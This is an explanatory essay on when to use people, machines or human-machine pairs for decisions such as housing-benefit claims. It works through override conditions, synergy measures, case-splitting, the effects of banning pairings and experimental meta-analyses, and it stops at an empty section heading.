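# Full automation or human-machine pairs: when to remove the person, ban the pairing or redesign it

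## The choice between a person, a machine and the two together

Software now makes or informs many decisions that people used to make unaided, such as who receives a welfare payment, which patients need urgent care and when a car brakes. An organisation that adopts such software must choose whether to assign each decision to a person, a machine or both. Regulators often favour both because they expect a person to catch the software's errors. But a person can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs, and the pair may then do more harm than the machine alone.

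An official, a machine or the two together can decide a claim for housing benefit. An official working alone reads the application, checks the payslips and tenancy agreement, and pays or refuses. A machine working alone takes the same facts from the form and tax records, applies the income limit, and issues the payment or refusal letter before anyone at the agency has seen the file. People wrote the software and may audit it every year, but they take no part in deciding individual claims. In a human-machine pair, both affect the same decision. For example, the software may recommend refusing the claim, and the official either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by making a different decision.

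An agency can also use people and machines without pairing them. With case-splitting, it might let software pay the simple claims and send the rest to officials who decide from scratch. The officials decide independently of the software only if they do not see its score for a claim.

### In the loop, on the loop, off the loop

Lawyers and engineers describe these arrangements by a person's place relative to a "loop", meaning the steps that lead to a decision. In their legal study *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say a human is in the loop when he or she takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm. A human on the loop oversees the process as it runs. Humans are off the loop when nobody does either. Their example is a company that uses software to scan job applicants' résumés and video interviews for signs of traits such as perseverance. If the software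 rejects candidates and nobody reviews the process, humans are off the loop. A recruiter who can change or approve an individual rejection is in the loop.

This definition does not require the person to be effective. It includes nominal reviewers, who formally approve decisions but lack the time, information or authority to change them, such as an official who approves hundreds of refusals a day without opening the files. Other scholars would count only people with meaningful influence. Crootof and colleagues chose the wider definition because laws regularly put people in positions where they cannot do what the lawmaker hoped. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a taxonomy of such set-ups and their failures, adds that many of the failures are outside the person's control, so blaming the person for them amounts to scapegoating.

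The answer also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. The passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but if the task is only moving the cabin to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared. A law that requires or forbids a human in the loop therefore has to state which task it means.

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task itself and relies on a person to supervise it, approve its output or take over. Driving has the most exact vocabulary for such systems. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard from which the familiar "levels" come, sorts driving automation by the roles that a design expects of the user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. Three of the six levels matter most for the choice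 between pairs and machines:

- At Level 2 the system handles steering and speed together while the driver supervises constantly. The driver must be ready to take control with or without a warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* puts it. A system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance in a motorway traffic jam is an example.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, but a person must stay ready to resume driving after a takeover request. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the scale, describes such a request as a notification that the person should start driving again promptly.
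- At Level 4 the system needs no person within its permitted conditions. In the older wording that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces, it performs the whole task even if a driver fails to respond to a request.

Cars at Levels 2 and 3 are semi-autonomous, and a Level 4 car operating within its conditions is a machine alone. But the levels describe the role the designer assigned to the driver, who might not perform it. They also do not determine whether someone will intervene. Crootof and colleagues point out that even a car that can drive itself anywhere has a human in the loop if liability rules give the occupant a reason to take the wheel.

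### The harms at stake

The plainest harm is error, when the agency refuses someone who qualifies or pays someone who does not. Errors can also fall unequally, whether a person or a machine decides. People are inconsistent. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team had unexpectedly lost. Software mostly gives the same answer to the same facts, but it will also apply a bias in its training data consistently to every claimant.

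A software fault can affect every claim in the country overnight, whereas one official's bad habit affects only one caseload. An arrangement with a good average record may therefore carry a small chance of disaster, and few trials run long enough to reveal it. Human-machine pairs can also fail disastrously. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flaw in an automated flight-control system that was inadequately covered in the pilots' training materials.

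A refused claimant also needs recourse, which means somebody who can explain the refusal and reverse it. Courts and agencies have long experience of questioning officials about their reasons, but less of questioning software, whose workings may be a trade secret or too complex to follow. Officials, however, are expensive and slow to train, and delays can harm claimants too. Someone who receives the correct payment only after being evicted has suffered part of the harm of a refusal. Reducing one of these problems can worsen another, since adding an official to provide recourse may lengthen the queue, and removing one to shorten it may leave nobody to hear a complaint.

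### Augmentation and synergy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pools the results of earlier experiments, distinguishes two standards for judging a pair. Augmentation occurs when the average pair does better than a person alone, according to an MIT Sloan article on the work. Synergy requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. It is negative when the pair does worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

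A person and a machine working together can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 housing claims, 600 of which qualify, and tries a person alone, a machine alone and the two together on the same files.

| Who decides | Qualifying claims refused | Non-qualifying claims paid | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Software alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
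| Official and software together | 30 | 120 | 150 |

The pair achieves augmentation because it makes 50 fewer errors than the official, but its synergy is negative because it makes 50 more than the software. In this example the official overrides 150 of the software's refusals, paying 50 people who qualified and 100 who did not. Whether overrides help on balance depends on how well the official can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

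Refusing a family that qualifies may do more damage than paying one that does not. If one wrongful refusal counts as much as *w* wrongful payments, the harm is 80*w* + 20 for the software alone and 30*w* + 120 for the pair. The two are equal at *w* = 2. Above that, the pair does less harm than the software even though it makes 50% more errors. A finding of negative synergy therefore always depends on the measure used, and counting every error equally means setting *w* to 1.

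Suppose officials make 200 errors on their own and 150 with software. A study that compares only these two arrangements would correctly report that the software helps, and an agency could use it to decide whether to give its staff the tool. To decide whether the staff should stay in the decision, the agency also needs to know how many errors the software makes alone, on the same cases and with the same measure of harm. If the software alone made 100 errors, keeping the officials would add 50, whereas if it made 190, keeping them would prevent 40.

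The figure is sometimes easy to obtain. If the software produces a complete decision, researchers can record it before the official sees it and evaluate it later. If the software produces only a score, they must first choose the cut-off at which a score becomes a refusal, and the result will depend on that choice. Nobody can safely run the comparison with a Level 2 car on a public road, because the car's design depends on a supervising driver. MIT Sloan reports Vaccaro's advice that organisations run randomised experiments on people alone, AI alone and the combination, because they tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

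### Three options and the exits from a ban

When a person and a machine perform badly together, a policymaker can remove the person and use the machine alone, ban the pairing, or keep both and redesign either one. In a redesign, the software might display the evidence behind a recommendation, or the agency might give the official fewer files and real authority to override the software.

A ban on the pairing forbids one arrangement without choosing another. Some of those who have to comply may go back to the person alone, others may move to the machine alone, and others may stop providing the service. Case-splitting, in which some cases go to the person and the rest to the machine, combines the first two options. In the example above, the pair makes 150 errors per 1,000 claims. If the agency goes back to officials, errors rise to 200, and if it moves to software, they fall to 100. If it closes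 the scheme, all 600 people who qualify go without.

When many agencies are under the same ban, its effect depends on the share of claims, *m*, that goes to software alone. If the rest return to officials and there are no closures, the expected number of errors is 100*m* + 200(1 − *m*), which is below 150 only if *m* exceeds one half. This threshold applies only if all errors count equally. Once a wrongful refusal counts more than twice as much as a wrongful payment, the pair in this example does better than both the official and the software, so the ban does harm however an agency responds.

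Mostly practical constraints decide whether a human-machine pair gives way to the person alone or the machine alone. An agency that has let its experienced staff go cannot easily return to relying on them, and a carmaker with a Level 2 product and no Level 4 system has no machine that can drive alone. Anyone who proposes banning a pairing should therefore forecast which of the two will replace it.

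### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers have seldom faced that forecast because they have mostly added people to automated systems. Rules that require or reward a human presence were already common in 2023, but Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned a human from the loop. They knew of only one scholar, Orly Lobel, who had proposed such bans, for cases where a person's involvement would introduce error and bias.

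They trace much of this to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that an automated system has a weakness, such as handling unusual cases poorly, and adds a person, who is good at such cases, expecting to get the strengths of both. Each premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because it ignores how the person and the machine will affect each other. The official added to judge unusual claims now sees every claim with a recommendation attached, perhaps has two minutes for each, and handles too few from beginning to end to keep the skill the job was meant to use.

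Crootof and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that meets debris it can't identify on the road. People improvise better than software, which is a reason to hand control to the driver, but a driver who receives control just before an impact has no time to improvise. They report that the American road-safety regulator found sixteen instances in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, gave up control less than a second before a crash. Handing over control that late did little for safety, though it could shift blame to the driver.

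Lists of this kind go back to Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts as editor, wrote the report for the American body that was planning future air traffic control. They considered four arrangements, from fully automatic control to control by people with better instruments, and then compared the two parties. People came out ahead in six respects:

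- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing information for long periods and recalling it when relevant
- reasoning inductively, from cases to principles
- exercising judgement

Machines came out ahead in five:

- responding quickly and with great, precise force
- repetitive work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- deductive reasoning, including computation
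- doing many things at once

The psychologists were more careful than many who later used their list. They noted that nobody could foresee what engineers might build. They also argued that people make poor monitors because long inactivity leaves them bored and sometimes asleep. A controller, they added, cannot take over in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. Their working principle was "machines should monitor humans". They thus warned against having people monitor machines, an arrangement that later lists have helped to justify. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to dispute the point and said that experiments could settle it.

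de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of which tasks people end up automating. They concede that some entries have aged (machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning) and that Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because giving a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses. To this de Winter and Dodou reply that talk of partnership between people and machines does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. The reply is fair as far as it goes. But the list can predict correctly that routine claims will go to software and still give no idea how well an official will perform on what remains, which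 is what a legislator needs to know.

A hybrid can also succeed. Crootof and colleagues mention that teams of chess players and computers for a time beat both people and computers playing alone. They say they could not agree on whether to delegate decisions to machines, so they take no side. Among them, Price expects medical AI to do great good and doctors often to add little to it, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make terrible mistakes. They do agree that a legislator who puts a person into an automated decision should first state what that person is there to do, and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

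## Theory: when a person adds to or takes from a machine's accuracy

Accurate software makes far more correct decisions than errors, so an official who reviews its decisions has many more chances to overturn a correct one than to fix an error. Simple algebra shows how good the official must be for review to be worthwhile.

### The override condition

Suppose software decides housing claims correctly with probability *m*. An official reviews every decision, corrects a share *s* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct answers. The pair gets a claim right if the software was right and the official left the answer alone, or if the software was wrong and the official corrected it. Its accuracy is

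*m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

This exceeds *m*, the accuracy of the software alone, only if

*s*/*f* > *m*/(1 − *m*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the software gives for each error. At 90% accuracy it is nine, so the official must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. An official who catches 30% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers lowers accuracy from 0.900 to 0.885. If the same official spoiled only 2%, accuracy would rise to 0.912. At *m* = 0.99 the ratio must exceed 99, and an official who still catches 30% of the errors can spoil only about 3 correct answers in 1,000 before accuracy falls.

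Doctors judge diagnostic tests by the same ratio. The official is in effect a test for software errors, and a test for a rare problem raises mostly false alarms unless it is very specific. Put more simply, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. An agency can check this by investigating a sample of overrides, without knowing *m*. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, only a third of the official's overrides were right, so the review did not meet this condition.

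Counting errors equally can be a mistake, however. If each error the official catches would have cost *k* times as much as each error the official introduces, the condition becomes

*s*/*f* > *m*/[*k*(1 − *m*)]

Suppose software reads 10,000 scans with 99% accuracy and all 100 of its errors are missed tumours. A doctor who reviews the scans finds 30 of those tumours but orders 495 needless follow-ups, 5% of the scans the software read correctly. The pair makes 565 errors, compared with the software's 100. But if a missed tumour does as much harm as 100 needless follow-ups, the software alone does 10,000 units of harm and the pair does 7,495. When the software's errors are rare but serious, review can therefore be worthwhile even if most overrides are wrong. At this doctor's rates, it reduces total harm if a missed tumour is more than 16.5 times as harmful as a needless follow-up (*k* > 16.5).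 The argument fails if the doctor also dismisses tumours the software had found, because those errors are also serious.

Review that once improved accuracy can reduce it when the software gets better. With *s* at 0.30 and *f* at 0.02, the official lowers accuracy once the software is right more than 93.75% of the time, which is *s*/(*s* + *f*). *s* and *f* would probably change too as the software improved. The official may be unable to see the errors that remain, which would lower *s* and so lower the software accuracy at which review starts to do harm.

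### Counting the same evidence twice

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what the reviewer knows that the machine does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of such knowledge with a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. After one positive finding, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, too low to justify a risky treatment. If both findings are positive and the two draw on different evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%, which is high enough to justify it.

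When the doctor and the machine have read the same X-ray, the second finding adds much less. To study this, Amin and colleagues model a person and a machine who estimate an unknown quantity, such as a household's true income. They make the following assumptions:

- The quantity and the errors in the evidence follow normal distributions.
- The world contains many equally informative clues. The person sees some, the machine sees some, and each averages what it has.
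- The harm of an estimate is the square of its error.
- The person sees the machine's estimate and then makes the decision.

Precision, which is one divided by the variance, measures the quality of each estimate. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If software has used ten documents and an official has read six of them, *λ* is 0.6.

A person who knows how much their own information overlaps with the machine's can work out what is new in the machine's estimate and give it the right weight. With the machine's help, such a person does at least as well as either would alone, because they can always ignore one of the two sources. As long as the person has some information the machine lacks, the pair is more accurate than either alone, so there is no reason to remove the person on grounds of accuracy.

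The result changes if the person treats the two estimates as independent when they share evidence, an error called correlation neglect. An official who reads a misleading payslip and then sees a software estimate drawn from the same payslip will take the agreement as confirmation. Write *b* for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, *h* for the person's precision, *a* for the machine's and *T* for the sum of the three. The expected harm of the pair is then

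1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. It vanishes when the two share no clues. The person alone does harm 1/(*b* + *h*), and the machine alone 1/(*b* + *a*). With *b* and *h* both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the formulas give these values:

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair, shared evidence counted twice | Pair, correct weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
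| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak machine slightly harms the person who double-counts. A machine as good as the person produces synergy. With a machine half as good again, the pair still does better than the person, but the machine does better without the person. The crossover, above which automation is best, lies at

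*a* = [*h* − 2*λb* + √((*h* − 2*λb*)² + 8*λh*(*b* + *h*))]/(4*λ*)

or about 1.21 here. It falls as the overlap grows. At an overlap of 0.25 the machine would need a precision of about 2.56 before the person became a hindrance.

Amin and colleagues find three patterns, depending on the overlap. Below one half, even a weak machine helps, and the pair is best until the machine passes the threshold. Between one half and an upper limit (0.75 in the example), a weak machine makes the person worse, a better one produces synergy, and a still better one should work alone. Above the upper limit, the pair is never best, and the machine should replace the person as soon as it is more precise.

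They conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. That is too strong even for their own model, in which the clues available to a machine limit its precision. If much of the evidence comes from a home visit that nobody records, the machine may never reach the threshold. The person in the model also knows exactly how accurate each source is, which real people often do not. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which radiologists ignored the correlation between their own information and the AI's, as the model assumes, but also gave the AI's information too little weight. The direction of the result seems more dependable than the formula's exact threshold. The whole case for automation here rests on a mistake in weighing evidence, so training or a display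 that separates new evidence from old would raise the threshold and could keep the person useful for longer.

### No free lunch

Choosing the right weights requires knowing how often the person and the machine are wrong on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows what can go wrong without that knowledge, even when both estimate their own uncertainty perfectly.

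Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions in which all errors count equally. Each party gives a probability, and each is calibrated, meaning that of the claims an official gives a 70% chance of qualifying, 70% do qualify. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following the more confident party. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that a rule can be reliable only if it always follows the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

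The proof works by constructing cases that defeat any other rule. The following 34 claims, which use the same construction, defeat the rule of following the more confident party:

| Claims | Do they qualify? | Official's probability | Software's probability |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
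| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the official gives five claims a 40% chance of qualifying, and two of them do. Deciding alone, the official makes five errors by refusing the two claims in the second row and paying the three in the fourth. The software alone also makes five. If the agency follows the more confident party, it makes six, because it pays all the claims in the first and fourth rows. Averaging the probabilities has the same result. The less confident party is right in both rows, but the agency cannot tell this from the probabilities.

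The table also shows two ways to reduce the errors. One is to let the official decide except when the software's prediction is certain. This corrects the decisions on the two claims in the second row and cuts the errors to three. The prediction must be truly certain, however. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the claims on which the official and the software disagree may be the same ones for which the 95% is wrong. The other way is to keep records of how claims turned out for each combination of probabilities. An agency with such records would learn that claims given 40% by one party and 80% by the other never qualify, and it would make no errors.

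Peng and colleagues add that independent errors can also make it safe to combine a person's judgment with a machine's. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more accurate than a single juror if the jurors err independently and each is right more often than not. A person and a machine that look at the same file may not meet these conditions.

The theorem describes the worst case. It does not show that a typical pair does worse than its members, or how often this happens, although Peng and colleagues note that most experiments pooled by Vaccaro's team did not find synergy. It also assumes that accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. When the output is a probability and the penalty is the squared error, a simple average of the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party. Pairing two competent parties does not guarantee good performance,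 so lawmakers need someone to collect data on how the two perform together.

### The case for splitting the cases

An agency with such data may not need people and machines to share decisions at all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) work out which cases to automate and which to leave to people. Their method uses a single curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing the machine's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the answer is "yes". The machine alone, if calibrated, is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At each value of *x*, the designer gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the machine.

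They estimated the curve by asking members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. To illustrate their estimates at three points, suppose there are 100 statements at each.

| Machine's probability that the statement is true | Machine alone, correct | Person told the probability, correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 76 | 73 |
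| 57% | 57 | 64 |
| 81% | 81 | 79 |
| Total | 214 | 216 |

Sending every case to the machine gives 214 correct answers, and sending every case to an assisted person gives 216. If the machine alone decides the first and third groups and people decide the second, the total is 221. The total rises because people no longer decide the cases where they would mostly override correct machine answers. Using the full curve, Agarwal and colleagues would automate every statement that the machine gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. In their online test, this policy was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the machine alone.

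If people weighed the evidence properly, automation would not bring this gain, because they could always copy the machine and *V*(*x*) would never fall below the machine's own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to people trusting their own information too much. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. This is a problem for the exception in the no-free-lunch theorem, because a person told to override the machine only when certain may feel certain far too often.

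After the machine had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the remaining cases added almost nothing to accuracy. The predicted accuracy was 75.1% when people saw the probabilities and 74.8% when they did not. In this setting, most of the benefit of using both a person and a machine came from dividing the cases between them rather than from pairing them. An agency could therefore avoid the interaction problems described above by not showing people the machine's predictions, with little loss of accuracy.

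Better machines also shrink the gain from splitting. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, using the same curve for human performance. The best split sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and has a predicted accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for the machine alone. Requiring an assisted person to decide every statement would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. This is the override condition, since the machine has improved while the people have stayed the same. These are projections, as nobody tested the newer model with new participants. Some of the machine's apparent errors also came from the answer key, which Agarwal and colleagues judged wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 disagreements they checked.

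The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the machine reports. This assumption can fail when the person and the machine share evidence, the situation that Amin and colleagues study. If people are uncertain about the same cases as the machine, sending them those cases will improve accuracy less than expected. In the test, people's assessments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, perhaps because people could search the web and GPT-4o could not. An agency whose officials and software read the same file should expect a smaller gain from splitting cases between them.

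### The ban condition

The effect of a ban on a pairing depends on where its users go, and the threshold from the housing example can be stated for any set of harms. Let *H* be the average harm of a decision by a person alone, *P* the harm of a decision by the pair, and *M* the harm of a decision by the machine alone. If a share *q* of the pair's users move to full automation and the rest go back to people, a ban reduces harm only if

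*qM* + (1 − *q*)*H* < *P*

With *H* = 8, *P* = 5 and *M* = 3, the left-hand side is 8 − 5*q*, so the ban helps only if more than 60% of users automate fully. With *M* = 6, the ban never helps, because harm would rise from 5 to 6 even if everyone automated. When the pair does better than a person alone, a ban therefore helps only if the machine does better than the pair and enough users switch to it.

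The reasoning reverses when the pair does worse than the person but better than the machine. If *H* = 4, *P* = 5 and *M* = 8, the ban helps only if fewer than 25% of users automate. When the pair does worse than both, a ban helps whether users automate or work alone. A regulator who knows only that a pair does worse than the machine therefore cannot tell which case applies, and also needs to know how well the person does alone.

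If a ban leads some users to stop providing the service, a larger share of users must move to full automation for the ban to reduce harm. In the first example, suppose 10% of users stop, causing harm of 20 for each decision they would have made. The ban then reduces harm only if more than 84% of all users automate, out of the 90% who remain. A ban that reduces harm may still be worse than a redesign. If 80% automated and the rest returned to people, harm would fall from 5 to 4, but a redesign that cut the pair's harm to 3.5 would do better, and nobody would need to forecast *q*.

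Users also differ in ways the averages don't show. Those who switch to full automation may have the easiest cases. The machine would then do less harm for them than it would for other users, while the people left with hard cases would do more harm. A regulator should estimate the harm from each option after the ban, based on the users who would choose it.

### Why firms stop halfway

Costs largely determine *q*. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate a system to buy for a task. They divide the task into a share *δ* that software could do and a remainder that only people can. A system with accuracy *a* removes a share *r*(*a*) of the human work in the first part. If the task costs *L* in wages without AI, its total cost with AI is

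[*δ*(1 − *r*(*a*)) + (1 − *δ*)]*L* + *κ*(*a*)

where *κ*(*a*) is the cost of building and running the system for a given volume of work. More accuracy saves more labour, but each further improvement costs more than the last, because AI systems need ever larger additions of data and computing power for the same gain. The firm stops where the next improvement would cost more than it saves. Depending on the task, that may be before it has bought anything, after it has automated part of the work, or when no human work remains in the part that software can do.

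Suppose an agency spends $1 million a year on officials, and software could do 60% of their work. A moderately accurate system costs $100,000 and takes over 70% of that work, which brings the total to $680,000. A system accurate enough to take over all of it costs $400,000, for a total of $800,000. Partial automation is cheapest, so the agency creates a human-machine pair. If a law then forbids the pairing, the agency will choose the more accurate system, since $800,000 is still less than $1 million. If that system cost $700,000 instead, the total would be $1.1 million, and the agency would go back to using only officials. Forecasting *q* requires this comparison for each type of user.

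Scale can make a more accurate system cheaper than partial automation. If ten agencies shared the development costs equally and running costs were negligible, the totals would be $590,000 with partial automation and $440,000 with the more accurate system. Li and colleagues find the same effect in estimates for computer vision that cover 420 tasks in 263 occupations and draw on a survey of 3,778 experts. When firms build their own systems, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work exposed to computer vision, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When one supplier serves a whole economy, the worthwhile share rises sharply, and adopters automate most of each task and leave a small remainder to people.

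Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often last, whereas Amin and colleagues expect full automation. They disagree partly because Li's team assumes that the firm must pay for every gain in accuracy, while Amin's assumes that the technology improves on its own. On both accounts, the spread of general-purpose models shared by many firms favours fuller automation. Li and colleagues take wages, tasks and output as given and count only savings in labour, so they leave out any benefit from machines that outperform people.

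For a regulator, the model's most important omission is the override problem. The model assumes that people finish the remaining work to the required standard and never replace a correct machine output with a wrong one. A pair can therefore be the cheapest arrangement for an agency but the most harmful for claimants, who suffer from its errors, so market forces alone will not remove such pairs.

### What the models leave out

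All these models treat the person's ability as fixed, although officials who mostly review may lose skill. In the first example, with *m* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02, if the share of errors caught drops from 0.30 to 0.15, the pair's accuracy falls from 0.912 to 0.897, which is below the machine's accuracy alone. Practice could also improve the person's ability. Amin and colleagues suggest that people might gradually learn how the machine's information relates to their own, but leave that for later research.

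The cases an agency handles also change. Suppose a new kind of tenancy reduces the software's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80. The official who catches 30% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers lowered accuracy before the change, but now raises it from 0.80 to 0.82. An agency that had dismissed its officials because of the old figures would have nobody to make that improvement. Keeping some people in practice insures against this. The value of that insurance, which none of the formulas above includes, depends on how often conditions change and how quickly anyone would notice.

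People may also act strategically. Agarwal and colleagues leave out designs that collect a person's opinion and combine it with the machine's, partly because people might exaggerate to get their way. Their test paid participants for accuracy and used politically neutral statements. An official who will be blamed for wrongly overriding the software, but not for wrongly approving its decision, has a reason not to correct its errors. Claimants and their advisers may learn which answers the software accepts, making it less accurate after an agency starts to rely on it.

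The comparison includes values other than accuracy only if someone can express them as a cost. The factor *k* accounts for grave errors in this way, and *H*, *P* and *M* could include delay. But a single average does not show whether most of the errors fall on the same group, or whether a refused family can appeal to anyone with the authority to hear them. A regulator might reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy to distribute errors more fairly or give families a way to appeal, provided that the person kept in the decision can deliver this.

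## Experiments comparing people, machines and pairs

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before anyone gave experts a computer's advice. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, but formulas are also cheaper and more consistent than experts.

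Meehl also described an exception. A formula might use a man's habits to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Such facts are too rare and too varied for a formula to include them all. A housing official, for example, might know that the factory named on a claimant's payslips burned down last week. But people also see exceptions where there are none, and overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to draw on, although interviews should help to reveal exceptions.

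### People with AI advice

Those studies mostly compared experts with formulas. To find out what happens when the two work together, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the combination. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons, or "effect sizes", because many tested several versions of a system.

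The experiments used different tasks and scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (average of the pairs − average of the comparison group)/*SD*

*SD* is the standard deviation of the two groups taken together, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. *J* corrects for small samples and is usually just below 1 (0.99 for two groups of 40). If the better party alone averages 80 points on a test, pairs average 77.7 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about −0.23. With a standard deviation of 2, the same *g* would mean a gap of less than half a point. A pooled *g* therefore shows which arrangement tends to do better, but not how many errors an agency would avoid by choosing it.

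Compared with people alone, the pairs did well, with an average *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. Compared with whichever party did better alone, the pairs lost, and the result varied with the task and the relative skill of the two:

| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
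| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Decisions about benefits fall in the second group, where pairs showed a loss.

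One experiment shows how relative skill matters. Its researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software for different tasks, two of which Vaccaro and colleagues describe in detail:

| Task | Machine alone, correct | Person alone, correct | Pair, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

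The software made 27 errors per 100 items on both tasks. With hotel reviews, the pair made 31 errors per 100, so people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With bird photographs, the pair made 10, so people corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Because the software was equally accurate on both tasks, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to raise accuracy on either task, and they did so only with the bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. These figures fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

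The effect of banning a pairing also depends on whether the person or the machine is better alone. Where the person is better, the average pair beats both, so a ban would lower accuracy whether users went on to work alone or switched to full automation. Where the machine is better, pairs beat people by 0.74 standard deviations and trail the machine by 0.54. Adding these averages puts the machine 1.28 standard deviations above the person, though this is only a rough estimate because each experiment has its own scale. Banning an average pairing of this kind would therefore raise accuracy only if more than about 58% of its users (0.74/1.28) switched to full automation.

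In over 95% of the systems, a person received the machine's output and made the final decision. The review is therefore mainly evidence about this arrangement, which lawmakers tend to prefer. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Their average synergy was positive (0.22), but it was based on four comparisons and could easily have been due to chance. Showing the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

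The standard also puts pairs at a slight disadvantage. Researchers learn which party was better alone only after the experiment, whereas an agency must choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. In a small experiment, chance also tends to inflate the score of whichever party finishes ahead. Results varied so much between experiments that the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular tool.

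### The same comparison with generative AI

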